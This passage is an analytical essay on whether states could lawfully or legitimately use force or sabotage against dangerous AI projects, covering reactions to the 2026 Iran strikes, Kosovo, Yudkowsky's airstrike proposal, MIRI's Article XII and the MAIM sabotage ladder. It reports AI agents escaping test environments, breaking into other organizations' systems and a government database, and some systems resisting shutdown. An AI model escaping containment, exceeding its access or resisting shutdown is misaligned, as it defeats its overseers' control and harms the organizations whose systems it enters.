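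The Israeli legal scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen try to explain this gap in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They had been more sympathetic to Israel's legal position than most of their colleagues, and in 2025 they considered the June attack part of a war that Iran was already waging through its allies. Their judgment that the 2026 attack was harder to justify therefore carries some weight.

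They report that Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported the operation, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand backed its aims without judging its legality. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was not the time to lecture allies. Spain, Italy and France criticized the operation on legal grounds, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. The list covers Western governments most fully. Worldwide, most governments took no definite side, and more opposed the attack than supported it.

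Shany and Cohen consider a return of "illegal but legitimate" as one explanation. The Iranian government had massacred protesters, armed militias abroad and threatened its neighbours, so other governments may have thought that it deserved little protection from the law. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, came closest to saying this. He conceded that the way the operation was conducted did not comply with the norms, but called it "justified for global security".

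Governments partly accepted the war, but that does not make it morally justified. It would have been very hard for the war to meet the Kosovo Commission's principles, because the attackers barely mentioned protecting victims once it began. Governments seem to have borrowed the Commission's conclusion but replaced its main reason with regional security.

The other explanation is the old "right of self-preservation". Nineteenth-century lawyers, drawing on writers such as Vattel, held that a state's first duty was to survive and that this duty could override its ordinary legal obligations. States used the doctrine to justify preventive attacks and interventions in neighbouring countries. Most lawyers think the UN Charter replaced it, but Shany and Cohen still see traces of it. In 1996, for example, the International Court of Justice declined to say whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful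 when a state's survival was at stake. Israel believes Iran is committed to destroying it, and the Council had not removed the threat.

A government that calls its use of force "illegal but legitimate" admits a breach and asks others to accept its reasons. If it claims self-preservation instead, it is saying that the law can't bind it when its survival is at stake, so it doesn't need anyone's agreement. It also decides for itself when that is the case. The self-preservation argument would suit an AI coalition acting for its own people better than the Kosovo argument would. But the country it attacked could make the same claim, especially if it believed that falling behind in AI would leave it at a rival's mercy.

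Shany and Cohen regard a revival of self-preservation as "highly problematic" and would prefer institutions to deal with such threats before they become existential. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026) accuses them of suggesting that the law must change to accommodate dissatisfied states. That is a little harsh, given how many warnings they attach. Still, Shany and Cohen attribute the gap to the law's failure to deal with serious threats, and a simpler explanation is that many of the governments that stayed quiet depend on the United States.

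### What silence shows

China's response to two American strikes on Syria shows that a state's silence about legality can't be assumed to mean approval. In April 2017 China declined to say whether the first strike was lawful. In April 2018 it said that a very similar strike violated the Charter, and it rejected both retaliation and "unilateral humanitarian interference" as grounds. The law had not changed between the two strikes, but President Xi Jinping was Trump's guest in Florida on the night of the first.

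Governments had good reasons to stay quiet in 2026 too. The law professor Rebecca Hamilton, in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), points to Trump's use of tariffs and other threats against governments that oppose him, and to Europe's dependence on American defence while Russia is at war nearby. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany said that they had not taken part in the attack, but did not say whether it was lawful. That same week all three countries had voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion, so they were plainly able to object to a breach of Article 2(4).

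Objecting to the attack could bring retaliation from the United States. Spain refused to let it use joint military bases on Spanish territory for the attack, and Trump threatened to block trade with Spain, as Ali (2026) recounts in *Silence of the lambs*. This is only one case, and governments that kept quiet may also have been glad to see Iran weakened. Merz said that Germany shared many of the attackers' goals. A foreign ministry can act out of approval, loyalty and fear at once, and outsiders see the same cautious statement whichever motive is strongest.

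Condemnation also reflects more than legal opinion. Shany and Cohen note that some states that condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it happened. The number of critics should therefore be interpreted as cautiously as the number of supporters.

In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A small state that sells most of its exports to the attacker is barely in a position to react. Nearly all the governments that supported the Syria strikes avoided defending their legality, so even outspoken support did little to establish a legal right.

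Acts that involve risk or sacrifice are better evidence than statements that a government accepts a use of force. Most NATO members supported the Kosovo campaign openly, and many supplied forces. Britain and France took part in the Syria strikes of 2018. In 2026 both stayed out of the attack on Iran and said so at once. By this measure, such force is less accepted, and in that sense less legitimate, than it was in 1999, even if governments now complain less. A coalition led by the United States to enforce limits on AI could expect countries that depend on American protection to stay similarly quiet. It would learn much more about their support from whether they offered bases, shared intelligence or joined an embargo despite some risk or loss to themselves.

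### What the attacks achieved

The four attacks differed in what had already happened and in what the attackers wanted:

| | Syria, April 2017 | Syria, April 2018 | Iran, June 2025 | Iran, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done or feared | Sarin had killed nearly eighty civilians | Gas had killed dozens | A future nuclear weapon, after earlier attacks by Iran and its allies | A future nuclear weapon and a growing missile force |
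| Main stated aim | Deter further use | Damage the programme and deter further use | Destroy the nuclear programme | Destroy missiles and the navy and prevent a nuclear weapon; at times, regime change |
| Attackers | United States | United States, Britain, France | Israel, United States | Israel, United States |
| Legal ground | None published | Humanitarian intervention (Britain) | Self-defence | Self-defence in a continuing conflict |
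| Result | Another chemical attack within a year | No later chemical attack on the same scale | Heavy damage, but inspectors lost access | Khamenei killed and a regional war; inspectors still shut out |

The attackers had the most support when the harm had already happened, the strike was brief and several states took part. The Syria strikes of 2018 had all three features, which makes it hard to say which one mattered most. The strikes may also have deterred further gas attacks, though Syria's army had nearly won the battle around Damascus and had less use for gas afterwards.

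The Iranian result is more worrying. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants but left the uranium unaccounted for. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day Israel first attacked. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency reported on 1 September 2026 that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location.

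Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

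Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The complaint is self-serving, because Iran had obstructed inspectors for years and still has a legal duty to admit them. But a government that expects another attack has a reason to hide its equipment, whether or not it wants a bomb.

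A coalition that wanted to limit AI would need inspectors even more than the IAEA needs them, because a laboratory can copy a trained model to another site in hours, while uranium is stored in heavy containers and enriched in large plants. If governments bombed a laboratory that had been open to inspection, the host country would probably bar inspectors from its other laboratories, and the coalition would know less about the danger than before the attack.

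## Proposals to use force against dangerous AI projects, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea of bombing a data centre to prevent superintelligence to a wide public in an article for TIME. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Other writers have since drafted a treaty that would permit such attacks, predicted that rival powers will sabotage each other's projects anyway, or argued that a ban could hold with very little force. Neither they nor Yudkowsky rely on Kosovo as a model.

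### The 2023 airstrike proposal

Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, responded to a recent open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He argued that six months was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap over time, because better methods would let developers achieve more with less computing power.

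He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a computing cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing large training runs required it. His argument was about survival and did not depend on what international law allowed.

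Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his plan would probably cause. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, readers argued about the question that bears most on law, which is whether a treaty can be enforced against states that haven't joined it. One objected that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty", and that this could not be called enforcing a treaty. Another replied that a state that openly made biological weapons without joining the Biological Weapons Convention could also expect sanctions and, eventually, perhaps force.

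The objection is legally correct. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its members did not bomb them for building nuclear weapons. The reply about biological weapons may well be a good prediction of what frightened governments would do, but it gives them no legal right to do it.

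Another participant in the discussion took "rogue" to mean a terrorist group or a reckless company working without its government's approval. But a data centre run by either would still be in some country, and bombing it without that country's consent would violate its sovereignty. A government that shared the alarm could close the site itself or invite foreign help, and force used at its invitation would generally be lawful. Force would be harder to justify if the government wanted the project to continue.

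### Article XII

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Article XII of a draft treaty published online with the book sets out when members could use force. Two months later MIRI researchers published a nearly identical article, with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues 2025). Under that agreement, the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

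Their agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². The ban's threshold is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded it about fourfold. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research that made AI training much cheaper or AI chips more efficient.

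Article XII calls the use of force and sabotage "Protective Actions". Its main terms are these:

| Part of the article | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is conducting or "imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence in breach of the limits |
| Earlier steps | Except in emergencies or when time is short, other approaches such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council |
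| Permitted actions | Necessary and proportionate measures, which may include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, military attacks on AI hardware and disabling particular facilities |
| Limits | As little harm to civilians and essential services as is practical; no use of the article as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or resources, or wider military aims; no annexation or permanent occupation |
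| Public statement | The attacker explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, says what would make it stop and commits to stopping then |
| Stopping conditions | The coalition certifies that the activities have ceased, or verifies that the target has lost or surrendered its chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed |
| Later review | The Executive Council decides whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and can respond to a violation with measures such as extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware or sanctions |

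Here "imminently" has the unusual meaning that forbidden work, rather than an attack, is about to begin, and that work might not harm anyone for months or years. A member could therefore strike a half-built data centre.

The aim of the work may also be hard to establish. A company could exceed the training limit because it wanted a better translation service. The article requires activities "aimed at" superintelligence, so a breach of the limit alone should not meet that requirement. But a suspicious government might treat any large secret training run as proof of the aim.

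The article does not require a member to appeal to the Security Council before attacking. An appeal is one of four examples of earlier steps, so a member could impose sanctions and visa bans, then attack without going to the Council. If a member did appeal and met a veto, the article would not oblige it to stop. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, by contrast, wanted states always to ask the Council before a humanitarian intervention.

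Scher and colleagues' agreement would also let a single member attack without the others' approval, since the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. A surprise inspection of a suspected site, by contrast, would need consensus in the Executive Council, and the host country would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

The researchers hope that fast procedures would persuade members to wait. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Members could use the same procedure to complain that another member had misused Article XII. The researchers concede that no agreement can prevent a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security.

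They spelled out the use of force because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written clause can also contain limits. Drafters of similar agreements often leave force out of the text and let members draw their own conclusions. Their reasoning is a reasonable answer to anyone who finds the article shocking, since governments that felt threatened enough might bomb a laboratory even under an agreement that never mentioned force, without any public statement or review afterward.

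The version published with the book would require the Executive Council to report on each review to a conference of all the members, so countries outside this small governing group would at least learn its conclusions. The later paper drops this requirement.

### Self-defence and states outside the treaty

Article XII claims that force would be lawful under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It says that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and might do so quickly. This stretches Article 51 further than Israel and the United States did over Iran, since they could point to earlier attacks.

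Consent is a better legal ground, at least among members. By joining, a government would agree in advance that the others could seize its chips or destroy its data centres, much as African Union members have accepted a right of intervention. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects when force is used. The draft also lets a member leave after twelve months' notice if it first gives up its large chip clusters or permanently disables them, and states that Article XII would continue to apply to it after it leaves. Its consent would end when it left, however, and the remaining members would need another legal ground for attacking it.

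They would also need one for a country that had never joined. Members would promise each other not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind the target or its allies. The members also could not give themselves a right to attack outsiders by treaty, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other agreement.

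The promise would still be politically valuable. After the Kosovo campaign, NATO's defenders had to infer acceptance from a failed draft resolution and governments' silence. A coalition with an Article XII would have written acceptance before any attack, but only from its own members.

Scher and colleagues list several precedents for such action, but not Kosovo. They cite the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII and its sanctions on Iran, which are precedents for action by the Council rather than by states without its authorization. They also cite Operation Desert Fox (the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998); Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly an American and Israeli operation; and the bombing of Iran in June 2025. These operations show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes without the Council's authorization,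 but they do little to show that the law permits it. For the rule that a state remains exposed after leaving the treaty, the researchers cite the Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which did not involve military force.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also cites the June 2025 strike as a precedent and calls this kind of enforcement "precedented in the world order". It predicts that most governments would join a ban once they understood the danger, and describes a hypothetical alliance of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom facing any country that refused. Four of those six are permanent members of the Security Council. If France, the fifth permanent member, also agreed, none would veto a resolution authorizing force, and the alliance could probably get one passed.

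Kosovo would become relevant if the coalition were narrower and a permanent member of the Security Council outside it were willing to use its veto. The coalition could still claim self-defence, but few governments would be likely to accept this. If it then admitted that the strike was illegal and asked to be judged on its reasons, it would be making the Kosovo argument, whatever its treaty said.

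### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expected force or sabotage even without a treaty. They reasoned that a government would fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence because the rival might lose control of it, or might keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Since either outcome would threaten the government's survival, they thought the government would disable the project before it was finished. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

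The fear of domination makes this theory much broader than Article XII's stated purpose. It predicts attacks even on a project that is safe and works as planned, purely because of which country owns it. That justification resembles the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation more than anything the Kosovo Commission would have recognized as legitimate.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

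1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Stealing a model, secretly degrading its training or causing its chips to fail more often.
3. Openly using cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Bombing the data centres or power plants.
5. Attacking on a much larger scale, or threatening assets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a saboteur could spoil one and leave little evidence. Projects would also be difficult to protect, since burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building a normal one. States have now shown that they will attack data centres in wartime. Iran struck several in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it did so to weaken its enemies' military and intelligence capabilities,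 according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*.

The theory hardly depends on law, because a threat can deter a government whether or not it is legal. Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence can work without long treaty negotiations, as long as governments understand that their rivals can and will sabotage them. They don't object to agreements, and hope the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but they expect governments to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force. An open cyberattack that wrecked a power plant would nonetheless probably breach the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and quieter sabotage could violate the target's sovereignty.

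Secrecy also makes it difficult for sabotage to be accepted as legitimate. NATO explained its reasons in public, and other governments could weigh them, however reluctantly. If a government secretly corrupted a rival's training run and denied it, nobody else would be able to judge whether the project had been dangerous.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states would believe threats of sabotage. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step should trigger sabotage. If China could not say where its limit was, the United States might treat the threat as a bluff and keep going. China might also be afraid to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an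 American data centre would be more dangerous than a cyberattack.

In a reply below their article, someone who appears to be a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests setting the limit at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. The commenter argues that such an effort would probably last for months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. This limit is more definite than "superintelligence", but a laboratory could hand its research over to AI gradually, and outsiders might not be able to tell when people had stopped contributing. Setting this limit also wouldn't make it safer to attack a nuclear power.

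### How much force would a ban need?

Some authors think governments would comply with a ban out of self-interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence as an example of the belief that a treaty would need very strong enforcement, and argues that it probably would not. Racing to build superintelligence could start a war, produce a system nobody controls, or concentrate so much power at home that democracy could not survive. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected others to.

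Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each of two states gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other state will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state does better by holding back whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. With these numbers, inspections could be quite unreliable and still give each side enough confidence to keep the agreement.

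The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the low value assigned to racing alone. A government that valued racing alone at 9 instead of 2 would hold back only if it thought the other side more likely than not to do the same. It would then want much better inspections, or a penalty large enough to make racing unattractive.

Katzke and Futerman expect that an American attempt to build superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They think fear of such a conflict might be "enforcement enough" once leaders understood the risk.

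Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed, because they wanted to show that the case for racing fails on its own assumptions. But the countries most likely to need coercing are those whose leaders disagree that the danger is so great. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a leader who sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and who might take the gamble. They are sure that those odds are badly wrong, but a leader who believed them would have no reason to keep to a ban except fear of punishment.

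In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky still supports airstrikes as a last resort but hopes governments would hardly ever need them. He compares the ban to tax law, which is ultimately backed by force but which people can obey without anyone being shot. An international authority would supervise the data centres that held the world's most powerful AI chips, and every country would know in advance the consequences of building one in secret. He rejects attacks by private individuals as wrong, and also as useless because other companies would continue the work and only a worldwide ban could stop them all.

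His example is North Korea, which he says is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats tell it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doesn't think North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its leaders would know that doing so would be disastrous for them. That is plausible, but they might also fear that they would soon lose power if they let foreigners bomb their territory.

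Yudkowsky calls such force lawful, meaning that governments would use it under rules everyone knew beforehand. A strike on North Korea could meet that description and still break the UN Charter if the Security Council had not authorized it. He wants the warning to be very plain, and mentions that historians suggest Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 went to war partly because they misread diplomatic language. A plain warning would probably make bombing less likely, but without the Council's authorization it would also be an illegal threat of force.

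## Whether a dangerous AI project could be sufficient cause

A coalition that bombed a data centre without the Security Council's authorization would have to defend the attack on its merits, as NATO did in 1999. The obvious test of whether the attack was legitimate, meaning morally justified, is the Kosovo Commission's three threshold principles. These concern the severity of the abuse, the aim of protecting the victims, and the choice of a method that can end the catastrophe quickly. The Commission had in mind people persecuted by their own government, so the coalition would have to show that the principles can also cover people whom nobody has harmed yet.

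### A harm that has not happened

By March 1999 Serbian and Yugoslav forces had been killing and displacing people in Kosovo for a year, whereas a laboratory close to building superintelligence may not have hurt anyone.

A series of incidents in 2026 is the nearest thing to a record of abuse. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own for long periods, escaped their test environments in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organizations' systems during similar tests. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International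 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

These break-ins fall far short of what the Commission meant by severe violations, but they could still support a forecast. NATO predicted worse abuses partly from what the same forces had already done, and a laboratory that had repeatedly lost control of its agents, hidden the fact and carried on would also have a record. That record would be good evidence of carelessness but much weaker evidence that the laboratory's next system would kill people on a vast scale, because nobody has seen an AI system go from breaking into a server to anything like that.

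The coalition might argue that the trigger doesn't require deaths. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2018 that the right to life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may violate it even if nobody dies. A government that let a company risk the life of everyone in the country would then already be violating human rights. This is probably the best way to fit AI under the first principle, but the same argument applies to governments that tolerate coal smoke, dangerous roads and laboratories that store lethal viruses, and nobody thinks their neighbours may bomb them for that. The coalition would have to argue that the risk from AI is far more severe, which other governments dispute.

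### Reckless endangerment and the four crimes

Three of the four crimes that R2P covers clearly do not apply to a company trying to build a profitable machine. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, war crimes require an armed conflict, and ethnic cleansing means driving a group out of a territory.

Crimes against humanity are the only category that could arguably apply. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, defines them as acts such as murder and extermination committed as part of a "widespread or systematic attack" on a civilian population. Training an AI system is not an attack on anyone. The Statute also generally requires that the accused intended the deaths or knew that they would follow in the ordinary course of events. A developer who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is reckless by almost any standard,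 but does not know that the deaths will follow, and few developers would keep building if they did know.

R2P would fit better if a government were building AI to commit one of the four crimes it covers, for example to exterminate a minority, though AI would then only be the weapon. The fear behind most proposals to stop superintelligence is that a system will escape its makers' control, and R2P as governments agreed to it in 2005 does not cover that case.

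UN members could extend the responsibility to protect by recognizing a fifth crime, that of knowingly exposing humanity to a grave risk of catastrophe. Many countries already punish people who recklessly endanger others, even if nobody gets hurt. The drafters would have to decide how large a risk counts, who measures it and which precautions are enough. Simon Chesterman, a critic of humanitarian intervention who has since turned to AI, doubts in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) that the law can easily define when a machine is too much like a human mind. A threshold of risk looks no easier to define.

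Governments could instead return to the broader test that ICISS proposed in 2001, which included mass deaths caused by state neglect. That would solve the problem of intention, but both versions of R2P concern a state's failure to protect its own population, and most of the people endangered by an uncontrolled AI system would live in other countries.

International law does have a rule about dangers to outsiders, and it comes from the same 1949 judgment that rejected Britain's excuse for sweeping mines in Albanian waters. The International Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It found Albania responsible for the deaths of dozens of British sailors because Albania had not warned of the mines that killed them. But it also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing the mines afterwards, though it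 imposed no penalty beyond declaring the violation. A government that shelters a reckless AI laboratory could be in Albania's position. The coalition would then have a real grievance, as Britain did, but no right to remove the danger by force.

The Security Council can already call a dangerous AI project a threat to the peace, so it needs none of these changes. They would matter to a coalition facing a veto, because it could then at least point to a standard that other governments had accepted before the crisis.

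### A coalition that would also be saving itself

The expulsions from Kosovo did not threaten lives in Paris or Chicago. By contrast, if an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, a coalition that stopped one would save its own citizens as well as the target state's. A coalition of one billion people would save about seven foreigners for each of its own citizens, so the act could satisfy the second principle even if its leaders thought mainly of their voters.

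Self-interest would make the coalition more reliable in some ways. NATO's governments kept ground troops out of the war partly because they doubted that their publics would accept heavy losses for Kosovo. A government that thinks its own people will die has a reason to accept losses, and to make sure afterwards that the danger is gone. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so every government should in principle be able to agree to a ban. If he is right, the coalition's interests here are the same as everyone else's.

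But the coalition would struggle to claim that it spoke for the people it was bombing. Most Kosovo Albanians wanted NATO's help, whereas people who live near an AI laboratory may think the danger is imaginary and value the jobs and medicines it promises. They would also suffer most if the strike led to a war. It can be right to save people who don't believe they are in danger, but a rescuer who can't appeal to their wishes ought to be more certain than usual.

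Fear also distorts states' judgment. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider why other states might attack the United States to keep it from acquiring powerful AI. One reason is that they might expect it to use the technology to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI could give any country so great an advantage, but they point out that governments act on what they perceive. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company whose AlphaGo program had beaten the best human Go players, to the power of the American state. Such analysts might draw a more alarming conclusion from a secret training run.

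A coalition afraid of domination would have trouble meeting the second principle in any case. If it mainly objects to which country would own the system, it is protecting its own position, and the target state's people might well be better off if the project succeeded. The coalition would also have a peaceful alternative. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals, for instance by making public commitments that it would harm itself by breaking. They see two serious difficulties: a country may break its promise once the gains from doing so become enormous, and its leaders, or their aims, may change. Still, they think reassurance is more likely to work when rivals are unsure what the United States could do or would want to do, which is the likely situation.

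A government cannot reassure others about loss of control, because it cannot promise how a system that nobody controls will behave. The humanitarian argument for a strike therefore depends heavily on which danger the coalition fears. Outsiders could judge this better by what the coalition had done with its own laboratories than by its speeches.

### What a strike would have to achieve

Under the third principle, the coalition would need good reason to expect that a strike would end the danger. Destroying a data centre removes the chips at one site, but the danger also comes from copies of the trained model, the knowledge of how to make another, and rival groups attempting the same thing. Researchers hold much of that knowledge, but they are civilians, and a coalition that claimed to be protecting people could not target them.

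Rival developers are probably the greatest difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. They were discussing voluntary pauses, but much the same reasoning applies to bombing. If a coalition destroyed the leading project, the danger would return when the runner-up reached the same point. Six months could be very valuable if governments used the time to agree on a general halt. Without a plausible plan for that, a strike would only postpone the danger, and it is hard to see how it could meet the third principle.

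The physical scale of AI development makes a general halt more practical than it might seem. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can easily see them. These facts make peaceful enforcement easier at least as much as they make military strikes easier. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter a country outside the agreement. If governments can stop a project by cutting off its chips, force is a last resort only when the project already has the chips it needs.

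Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips may soon make large projects unnecessary, and nobody could monitor the small ones. Chesterman expects that a ban alone may drive the work underground or offshore. Bombing would give developers a stronger reason to hide, as it seems to have done in Iran.

Timing is also a problem, because a strike is most likely to work before the system exists, when there is nothing to copy but the evidence is weakest. Article XII allows members to act at that stage, when someone "imminently intends" to begin forbidden work. If the coalition waits, the evidence should improve, but the system may spread. The most convincing proof that nobody could control a system would be its escape, and by then a strike would probably be too late. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were acting inside another company's systems before anyone stopped them.

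### Where scientists and governments stand

Scientists agree more about the lack of safeguards than about the probability of disaster. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly had created to record consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy, published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026). According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and said that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. This is a serious finding, but the absence of a guarantee does not mean that a catastrophe is likely.

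An earlier assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), drew on contributors from universities, research institutes and think tanks in several countries. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, discussed it at a session in February. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he acknowledged deep uncertainty and cited the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a notable change since 2025.

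Estimates of the risk vary a good deal. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure, and the survey is now old by the standards of the field. Bengio said 20 per cent in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10 to 25 per cent for something going catastrophically wrong. All these figures are judgements, because nobody has built a superintelligence whose effects could be measured.

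Many people who disagree about the odds still want a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in late 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the work. Chesterman puts the number of signatories at about 68,000, and Browne counts more than 800 prominent figures among them. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Statement does not mention force, so signing it does not show support for an air strike.

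Governments disagree about whether the dangers of AI call for international limits. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio told it that "the dangers are real and imminent". Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said that the heads of the AI companies were right to warn that the world could not leave the problem to them. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister compared AI to the atom and called for international regulation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure".

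China is more open to international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to oversight within the UN. The United States and China have reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He wanted common methods for evaluating and verifying the risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

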